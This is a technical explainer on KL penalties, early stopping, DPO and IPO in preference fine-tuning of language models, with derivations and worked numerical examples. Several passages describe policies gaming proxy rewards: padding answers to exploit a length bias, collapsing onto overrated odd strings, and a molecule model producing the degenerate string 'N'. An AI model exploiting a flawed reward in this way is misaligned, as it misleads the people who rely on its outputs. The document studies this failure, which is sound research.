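# KL regularization and early stopping: how preference fine-tuning stops short of maximizing reward

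## Preference fine-tuning and three meanings of convergence

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model using people's judgments of its responses. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to score responses by predicting which ones people prefer, then change the language model so that its responses score higher. They usually don't maximize the score. Some subtract a penalty that grows as the language model departs from a fixed starting point (KL regularization), some end training while the score could still rise (early stopping), and many do both. The score is only an estimate of what people want, and it tends to become less reliable as the language model's responses become less like the text used to train the second model.

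### From a pretrained model to a policy

A pretrained language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x) and called a policy in reinforcement learning. Pretraining fits this distribution to a huge body of text, but predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

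In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) closed that gap in stages to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Their contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 prompts, which is easier than writing a good answer and much easier than scoring answers consistently out of ten.

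From such comparisons developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). The link between the number and the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences in score matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A text that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The formula also allows for disagreement, which is common. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) picked the best of four texts themselves and agreed with one another only about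 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The last stage is policy optimization, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the network's parameters so that responses that scored better than expected become more likely. It limits how far the policy can move in a single update, but that limit refers to a recent version of the policy, so many small steps can still add up to a long journey. Something else has to tie the policy to its starting point. The common choice is to maximize

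average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model, usually the supervised model from which this stage began, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it.

### What KL divergence measures

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

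Suppose a prompt allows only a short answer and a long one. The reference model gives each 50%. After fine-tuning, the policy gives the long answer 90% and the short one 10%. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

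Averaging over the reference model's responses instead gives a different value, KL(π₀ ‖ π) = 0.51. The gap can be far larger. If the policy always gives the long answer, KL(π ‖ π₀) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite, because the reference model still produces a response that has zero probability under the policy. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people often call it "KL distance", and the order matters in practice. Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the order used in the training objective heavily penalizes responses that are improbable under the reference model, with almost no penalty for responses that the policy has stopped giving.

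The formula sums over every possible response, which is infeasible for real text, so developers sample responses from the policy and average log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). A single sample can give a negative value (the short answer above contributes log 0.2, or about −1.6), though the true average is never negative.

A reported KL value is also ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it is per token or for the whole response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the per-token terms and grows with length. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue a passage by 24 tokens and steered them to a KL of 6 nats in one task and 10 in another over the whole continuation, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At the same per-token rates, a 500-token answer would have a KL of 125 or 208 nats.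 A KL of 0.3 may therefore mean that the policy has hardly changed, if it is for the whole response, or that it has changed a great deal, if it is per token. Values here are for the whole response unless otherwise noted.

### Where the penalty came from

This kind of objective predates its use in chatbots. KL control, a branch of optimal control theory, studies agents that maximize a reward while staying close to some prior behavior. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to models that generate sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, but its melodies lacked direction and repeated themselves, with 63% of the notes in excessively repetitive passages. They then based a reward on rules from a composition textbook and trained a second network to maximize that reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the first network. Multiplying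 by c gives the objective above, with c in place of β.

Repetition fell almost to zero. The prior's contribution is clearest in the network that Jaques and colleagues trained on the rules alone. That network satisfied the rules but lost what the original model had learned from songs. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original model, about the same as picking at random among the 38 available actions. Jaques and colleagues trusted neither the rules nor the training data alone, because both were incomplete guides to good music, and this reason for the penalty still holds. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the network collected reward by producing the one-letter string "N" or an endless chain of carbon atoms, and they had to patch the reward by hand.

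Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human choices. They used the KL penalty to keep the policy from moving far outside the range of text on which the reward model is valid, and to preserve variety in the output. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only how happy or vivid a passage was. Without the penalty, the model trained for positive sentiment produced strings of upbeat words with no grammar.

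A coding error in the same project showed that the KL penalty can keep output fluent but does not correct a bad reward. The error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL term, so overnight the model was trained to produce text that people would rate lowest while staying close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model wrote fluent text of that kind whatever the prompt.

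According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty of this sort. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a closely related method as the consensus recipe, which is to choose a KL budget (a maximum divergence from the reference model) and keep the policy within it. Early stopping can also limit divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set β to zero in most of their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that divergence rose steadily during training, so in such a run the stopping time determines how far the policy moves from the reference model.

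### Overoptimization

All these restraints exist because of overoptimization. The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is what people actually want from a response. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward stalls or falls. (Aouad and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the true reward has to fall.) It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that it differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimized model has improved at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts.

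Answer length is a familiar example. People comparing two answers often prefer the longer one, sometimes because it contains more and sometimes because it looks more thorough. A reward model learns this correlation, and the policy can then easily raise its score by adding words. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They ran PPO on three tasks, grouped the responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands, and compared scores within each band. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and about 2% of the increase in reward remained once length was held equal. On a multi-turn conversation task 27% remained, and on technical questions 53%. They also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. A simulated judge preferred the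 resulting WebGPT policy to the supervised model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model.

This is evidence that the proxy had become largely a measure of length. It is harder to say whether this is overoptimization in the strict sense, because the simulated judge did prefer the trained models, but Singhal and colleagues warn that the judge may itself favor long answers. Detecting a fall in the true reward requires a way to measure it. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and found that the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

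A stronger KL penalty only sometimes shortens answers. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty coefficient, WebGPT answers shrank to 120 tokens, but on the conversation task the average length rose from 94 to 97. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also found that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

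### Plateau, target and maximum

Because developers deliberately restrain training, it matters what they mean when they say a run converged. The word can refer to at least three different conditions.

*Convergence to the reward maximum* means that the policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest proxy reward. *Convergence to the tilted distribution* means that the policy has reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective. This optimum, written π*, is the reference distribution reweighted in favor of high-reward responses. A *plateau* means that the training curve has gone flat, whether or not the policy is close to either optimum.

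In a simplified example, a run with β = 0.25 has a single prompt with three possible responses: a short answer, a long answer, and a string of odd tokens that the reward model overrates. The reference model would produce the odd string once in 100,000 tries, and training draws 10,000 samples. If the string stays that rare, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears, and PPO cannot reinforce a response it has not sampled. The policy settles into a balance between the short and long answers, and the training curve flattens.

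| | Proxy reward | Reference model | Policy at the plateau | Tilted distribution | Reward maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0 | 70% | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Long answer | 0.5 | 30% | 76% | 49% | 0% |
| Odd string | 3 | 0.001% | about 0.001% | 36% | 100% |
| Average proxy reward | | 0.15 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 3 |
| KL from reference, in nats | | 0 | 0.45 | 3.76 | 11.5 |

In this run, reward holds steady at 0.38 and divergence at 0.45 nats, but neither curve shows that the optimum of the training objective has a reward of 1.32 and a divergence of 3.76 nats. The maximum reward is higher still, and even perfect training would not reach it at this β. Falling short was lucky here because the rare response that the policy missed was worthless. If that response had been excellent, the policy would have missed a good answer and the curves would have looked just as flat.

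Real runs also stop short for practical reasons, such as a fixed number of samples. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a known function as the reward, so they could estimate the best reward attainable at a given divergence from the reference model by sampling many continuations from that model and reweighting them. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the trained model's reward was still significantly below that optimum. Much longer training largely closed the gap.

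Researchers do not distinguish between these conditions. Gao and colleagues write that a KL penalty makes the gold score "converge earlier", meaning that its curve flattens sooner. Singhal and colleagues use "convergence failure" for runs in which the reward never rose. Neither usage indicates how close a policy came to the optimum of its objective.

The difference matters for predicting a system's behavior from its training. Formal results about trained systems often assume that training found the policy with the highest expected reward, or that it settled into an equilibrium, and derive what such a policy would do. A convergence-based safety argument is one whose conclusion about a system depends on that assumption. If the assumed optimum is the reward maximum, any run with a working KL penalty violates the assumption by design. If it is the tilted distribution, a run may or may not satisfy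 the assumption, and a flat curve isn't enough to tell. The mismatch alone doesn't refute a conclusion, which may still hold when the assumption is only roughly true, or for some other reason. But when practitioners stop short on purpose, it remains an open question which conclusions about converged systems apply to the models they actually train.

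## Deriving the distribution that the penalized objective aims at

The penalized objective has an exact optimum, and finding it takes a few lines of algebra. The reward-only case comes first because it shows what the penalty prevents. Suppose throughout that a prompt has four possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 |
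| D | 0.01 | 4 |

The mathematics is the same whether D is an excellent answer that the reference model rarely gives or a bad one that the reward model overrates.

### The optimum without a penalty

Without a penalty, training maximizes the average reward, Σ π(y|x) r(x, y). For the reference model this is 0.60 · 0 + 0.30 · 1 + 0.09 · 2 + 0.01 · 4 = 0.52. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to D adds 0.04, and moving one from C to D adds 0.02. Such moves keep raising the average until D has all the probability, so the optimal policy always answers D, with an average reward of 4. If several responses tied for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them would be optimal.

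Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that neither perfect exploration nor a reward that captures human preferences perfectly would prevent it, because the objective does not reward variety. The symptoms are repetitive and less fluent text, which earlier researchers had seen in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They concede that someone who asks for a summary may want only the best one, but argue that a full distribution is still worth keeping, partly because it lets developers measure how uncertain the model is.

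### Adding the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible responses. Combining the sums and dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization:

−J(π)/β = Σ π(y|x) · { log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β }

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

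−J(π)/β = Σ π(y|x) · log{ π(y|x) / [π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] }

The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets summed to 1 over all responses. They usually don't, so let Z(x) be their sum:

Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each term by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The terms in square brackets are therefore Z(x) · π*(y|x). Substituting this, and using the fact that the policy's probabilities sum to 1, gives

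−J(π)/β = KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

or, rearranged,

**KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z(x) − J(π)/β**

Z(x) depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. Raising J therefore brings the policy closer to π*, as measured by this divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only at π*, so π* is the only optimum. Its score is β log Z(x).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the same derivation and credit the result to earlier work on reinforcement learning. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove the identity for any finite set of options. Both proofs let the policy be any distribution. A real network has a fixed number of parameters and may be unable to represent π* exactly. If so, the identity still holds, but the divergence can't reach zero.

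With β = 1, the calculation for the four responses is:

| Response | π₀ | exp(r) | π₀ · exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.228 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.09 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.253 |
| D | 0.01 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.208 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.626 | 1 |

The average reward rises from 0.52 to 1.648. The formula for π* also gives a shortcut to its divergence from the reference model, because log(π*/π₀) equals r/β − log Z for every response. Averaging over π* gives

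KL(π* ‖ π₀) = 1.648/1 − log 2.626 = 1.648 − 0.966 = 0.68 nats

With β = 0.25, the exponent is four times the reward. The multipliers become 1, 54.6, 2,981 and about 8.89 million, and the products are 0.6, 16.4, 268 and 88,861. Their sum is Z = 89,146, so D has 99.7% of the probability. The average reward is 3.993 and log Z is 11.398, so the divergence is 3.993/0.25 − 11.398 = 4.58 nats. A policy that always answers D has a divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats, so at this β the optimum has almost collapsed to D.

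By the identity, a policy's divergence from π* at β = 1 is the gap between its score and the optimum's score of 0.966. The reference model incurs no penalty and scores 0.520, so its divergence is 0.966 − 0.520 = 0.446 nats. The collapsed policy scores 4 − 4.605 = −0.605, which is worse than no training, and its divergence is 1.571 nats. At β = 0.25 the collapsed policy scores within 0.001 of the optimum, so an objective can include a penalty that does very little to prevent collapse.

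For real text, Z(x), like the KL divergence, is infeasible to sum exactly, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to whole sequences of an agent's steps in an environment, and describes exact sampling from the resulting distribution as intractable even with full access to the model.

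### How the optimum responds to β, the reward and the reference model

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference", and β sets how steep the tilt is:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 10 | 56.8% | 31.4% | 10.4% | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.003 |
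| 1 | 22.8% | 31.0% | 25.3% | 20.8% | 1.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 5.9% | 13.1% | 79.4% | 3.50 | 3.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.0007% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.99 | 4.58 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 | 4.61 |

π* approaches the reference model as β grows and approaches collapse as β shrinks toward zero. For β between these extremes, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. At β = 1 that threshold is 0.966, so B, with a reward of 1, barely gains. At β = 0.5 the threshold rises to 1.81 and B loses most of its share, although its reward is above the reference model's average.

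The derivation divides by β, so it doesn't hold at β = 0, where there is no KL penalty and the optimum is simply to maximize reward. Lambert lists the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those that dropped the penalty for training tool-using agents, and he notes that the equivalence between maximizing J and approaching π* doesn't apply to such runs.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

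π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] · exp{ [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β }

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, at every β. If B's reward were also 4, B would remain 30 times as likely as D, and their probabilities would approach 96.8% and 3.2% as β approached 0. Without the penalty, any split between the two would maximize expected reward. The upper bound on the divergence would also be lower, at log(1/0.31) = 1.17 nats, because the reference model already gives 31% of its probability to the best responses.

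The same ratio shows how large a reward lead an unlikely response needs to become as likely as another. D starts out 60 times less likely than A, so at β = 1 it needs a lead of log 60 = 4.09 points. Its actual lead is 4, so it ends up slightly less likely than A, at 20.8% versus 22.8%. A response that starts out 10²⁰ times less likely than A would need a lead of 46 points at β = 1, or 11.5 points at β = 0.25. If the reference probability is exactly zero, no finite reward is enough, because any multiple of zero is zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so a strange response can usually still become likely if its reward is high enough.

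Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change π*, just as it doesn't change the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on π* as dividing β by 10. It is therefore hard to judge the strength of a penalty from β without also knowing the scale of the reward.

### A hard KL budget

Maximizing reward within a KL budget, instead of subtracting a penalty, leads to the same family of distributions. Suppose that the tilted distribution for some β has a divergence of exactly K nats, and compare it with any other policy π whose divergence is at most K. Since π* maximizes the penalized objective,

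(average reward of π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ (average reward of π*) − β · K

Rearranging gives

average reward of π ≤ (average reward of π*) − β · [K − KL(π ‖ π₀)]

The term in square brackets is not negative, so no policy within the budget can earn more than π*.

Every budget between zero and the ceiling has a matching β, because the divergence of π* rises continuously as β falls (unless all the rewards are equal, in which case changing the policy can't increase the average reward). In the example, a budget of 1 nat corresponds to β ≈ 0.87 and an average reward of 1.94. A budget above 4.61 nats has no effect, because even the collapsed policy's divergence is below it.

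A limit on the average divergence across prompts gives every prompt the same β, and the optimal policy diverges more on prompts where reward is easier to gain. Setting a separate limit for each prompt generally requires a different β for each.

### Training without a reward model

The formula for π* turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to get direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

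r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios for A to D are −0.97, 0.03, 1.03 and 3.03. Adding log Z, which is 0.97, recovers the original rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Z would normally be the obstacle, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π*(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

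where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For C against B the difference is 1.03 − 0.03 = 1, and σ(1) is 73%, the same answer as the rewards give.

DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and adjusts it until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. For a comparison in which people chose y_w over y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. It falls to 0.27 when the chosen response leads by one point of implied reward, and to 0.02 when it leads by four. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

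They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, every reward function is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π₀), differing from it only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. DPO and reward-model training therefore have the same optimum, provided that a best fit to the comparisons exists and the reward model reaches it.

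Methods that share an optimum can still produce different policies. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared methods across 22 runs with different settings. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. No policy can earn more reward than the tilted distribution at the same divergence, so by these measurements the PPO runs with the true reward had not reached it.

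### When preferences are nearly deterministic

Azar and colleagues object that the best fit may not exist. Under Bradley-Terry, an 80% preference implies a reward difference of log 4 = 1.39, a 99% preference implies 4.60, and a 99.9% preference implies 6.91. The step from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as the step from 50% to 91%, although it changes far fewer choices. If people always choose one response over another, the reward difference has to be infinite. The ratio formula then gives the losing response zero probability for any finite β, even though the penalty is still in the objective.

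Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look so. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favor it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A single comparison is always unanimous, so a response that appears once and loses has an implied reward of minus infinity. Azar and colleagues expect this to be common when there are many possible responses and few comparisons.

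They think ordinary RLHF is less exposed because developers regularize its reward model, which keeps it from fitting the data perfectly. The model's scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. Its loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so it has no minimum at any finite gap.

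This is a claim about the optimum, and a run that stops early may be far from it. The gap has to reach 46 nats at β = 0.1, but only 4.6 nats at β = 1, to imply a 99% preference, so β still affects how far the policy moves before a given stopping point. When the data are unanimous, though, stopping early, rather than β, keeps the policy from collapsing. Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a partial remedy but want an objective whose optimum stays close to the reference model.

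Their solution, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with a probability of winning:

average probability that π's response beats one drawn from μ − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here μ is the distribution of competing responses. (Azar and colleagues write τ for the coefficient. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) puts 1/β in front of the KL term instead, so a large β there means a weak penalty.) The derivation of the optimum is the same as before, with each response's average win probability in place of its reward. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio of two responses' probabilities can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

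Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses that start at 50% each, where the first always beats the second. Against an opponent drawn evenly from the two, the first response wins 75% of the time and the second 25%, counting a match against itself as half a win. The IPO optimum gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The DPO optimum gives it 100% at all three values of β.

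IPO's training loss reflects the same change. For each comparison, it penalizes the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a fixed target, 1/(2β), so the loss rises if the gap grows past the target. Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three abstract options rather than on language models, using three comparisons that ranked the options consistently. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO came to always choose the top option at every β they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong.

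Bounding the reward obscures how much better one response is than another. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, responses A to D beat samples from the reference model with average probabilities of 0.39, 0.61, 0.79 and 0.96. D's reward is two points higher than C's, but its win probability is only 0.17 higher. At β = 1, the IPO optimum gives D 1.6% of the probability, compared with 20.8% under the original reward. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether D's original reward was accurate. A β chosen for one method is a poor guide to the right value for the other.

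Like DPO's loss, IPO's depends only on the probability ratios between responses that appear in the comparisons. Azar and colleagues' uniqueness proof therefore requires the comparisons to cover every response that the reference model can produce, and they show that there are infinitely many minimizers without this coverage. If the data compared only A, B and C, a policy could give D almost any probability without changing either loss, as long as the ratios among the other three stayed the same. D's probability would then depend on how the network generalizes, because neither method computes a KL term on the policy's own samples that would constrain it.

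*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports results consistent with this weakness. After training on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, both DPO and IPO models did significantly worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. A model trained with an explicit term for staying close to the reference model kept its performance. The lower scores don't identify the cause, but IPO's bounded reward was evidently not enough to preserve abilities that the preference data didn't cover.

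## Reading that distribution as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule revises a probability distribution in light of evidence. It multiplies each possibility's probability before the evidence arrives (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true (the likelihood), then rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior. The tilted distribution has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the better way to understand KL-penalized fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for it.

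### Turning a reward into evidence

A likelihood has to be the probability of something. Korbak and colleagues introduce an event, written O = 1, which means that the response is optimal, and define its probability as exp(r) with β = 1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, they require rewards to be zero or negative. The four responses above meet that condition if their rewards drop by 4, which doesn't change π*:

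| Response | Prior (π₀) | Shifted reward | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior (π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.0110 | 22.8% |
| B | 0.30 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.0149 | 31.0% |
| C | 0.09 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.0122 | 25.3% |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 | 20.8% |
| Sum | 1 | | | 0.0481 | 100% |

We can picture the event as a response passing an acceptance test. We draw a response from the reference model and keep it with probability equal to its likelihood, exp(r/β). Otherwise, we discard it. The responses we keep follow π* exactly. The test accepts 4.8% of draws at β = 1 and 1.0% at β = 0.25.

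### Training as variational inference

Exact posteriors are usually infeasible to compute, so variational inference instead searches for the closest distribution in some manageable family. For a language model, that family is every distribution the network can represent.

The search needs an objective. For any policy π that gives every response some probability, the overall probability of passing the test is

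P(O = 1) = Σ π(y|x) · [π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)) / π(y|x)]

This is an average over the policy's responses. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log P(O = 1) ≥ average of r(x, y) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

The right-hand side is the penalized objective at β = 1. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound because it can't exceed the log-probability of the evidence. For other values of β, r/β replaces r.

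By the identity derived earlier, the gap between the two sides is the policy's divergence from π*, so raising the objective is the same as making the policy a better approximation to the posterior.

### Control as inference

The derivation comes from an older line of work that treats decision-making as inference. Levine (2018) reviews it in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* and traces versions of the idea to Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen and Toussaint. An agent moves through a series of states, and each step has an optimality event with probability exp(reward). Levine concedes that this might look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". He defends it by showing that conditioning on optimality at every step weights each path's probability in proportion to the exponential of its total reward.

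The method is exact when actions have predictable consequences, but it favors gambles too strongly when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 4 and otherwise no reward. The gamble's average reward is only 0.4, but its average likelihood is 0.1 · exp(4) + 0.9 · exp(0) = 6.36, compared with exp(1) = 2.72 for the safe action. Conditioning on success therefore raises the probability of choosing the gamble to 70%. This happens because conditioning changes the gamble's odds as well as the agent's choice, even though the agent controls only the choice. Levine's variational approximation corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change, which lowers the probability of choosing the gamble to 35%.

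This problem doesn't arise for a single written answer, because adding a token to a text has only one result. The actions of agents that use tools can have random results, so for these agents the exact posterior over sequences of events may differ from the best policy that training could produce.

### Separating the target from the approximation

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. The reward may define the wrong target, or training may fail to reach the target. Both happened in the three-response run described earlier. The target favored a worthless string, but PPO never found that string, which hid the flaw in the target.

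The target can also be defined without a numerical reward. If a chatbot must never swear, developers can give responses that contain swearing a likelihood of 0 and all others 1. The posterior is then the reference model's distribution without the forbidden responses, and the others keep their relative probabilities. Banning A in the example leaves B with 75%, C with 22.5% and D with 2.5%.

Sampling can also approximate the posterior without retraining the language model. The acceptance test does this, but it is slow when few responses pass. Hwang and colleagues developed a faster method, Agentic Monte Carlo, for models that outsiders can use but not retrain. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At certain steps, a smaller trained model predicts how much reward each attempt will go on to earn, and the method drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. The samples approach the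 posterior as the number of attempts grows without limit.

Hwang and colleagues used 15 attempts in their main experiments. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.25 with one attempt, 0.62 with the best of 15 independent attempts and 0.67 with their method. With the small model Qwen-2.5-3B and 25 attempts, their method outscored published results for the same model fine-tuned with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On TextCraft, a crafting game, their method scored 0.79 with GPT-5.1, while independent attempts scored 0.89. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their method discarded some promising attempts.

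These scores show that sampling can substitute for training, but they don't measure how close the samples were to the posterior. Hwang and colleagues reported the highest-reward attempt in each batch, which is not a random draw from π*. Their reward predictor is also an approximation.

### Divergence or reward

Penalized training both raises a reward and reduces a divergence, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that it succeeds because it reduces the divergence. Their evidence is that maximizing reward without minimizing a divergence leads to degenerate text, while minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

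The evidence for the second half is generative distributional control (GDC), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced in 2021. GDC also trains a model toward a target distribution, but it minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the target's responses. Penalized training minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's responses. Because GDC averages over the target's responses, its objective is not the expected reward of any policy. Korbak and colleagues report that its results are comparable to those of penalized reinforcement learning. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak concludes more broadly that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching.

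The two divergences penalize different mistakes. If a policy never answers D but otherwise has the same proportions as π*, KL(π ‖ π*) is only 0.23 nats, while KL(π* ‖ π) is infinite, so an exact version of GDC's objective would rule out this policy.

Estimating that objective from samples brings the difficulty back. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) analyzes a related method that samples responses from the reference model and trains the policy to imitate them, weighting each response by exp(r/β). In a typical batch of 100 responses, D appears once, and its weight of 54.6 gives it about a fifth of the total, which is the correct share. But 37% of batches of that size contain no D, so the policy learns nothing about D from them. Fan argues that this kind of method needs supervised training first. In his experiments on Qwen3 models, methods with equally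 fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but different updates when coverage was poor.

GDC shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary, but not that reward is unimportant, because its target favors some responses over others. For the penalized objective, no experiment could separate the two explanations, since raising the objective and approaching π* are the same thing. The first half of the argument is also about the optimum, whereas the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 that omit the KL penalty suggest that developers can maximize reward alone for the length of a real run and still get a usable model.

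### The conditioning hypothesis

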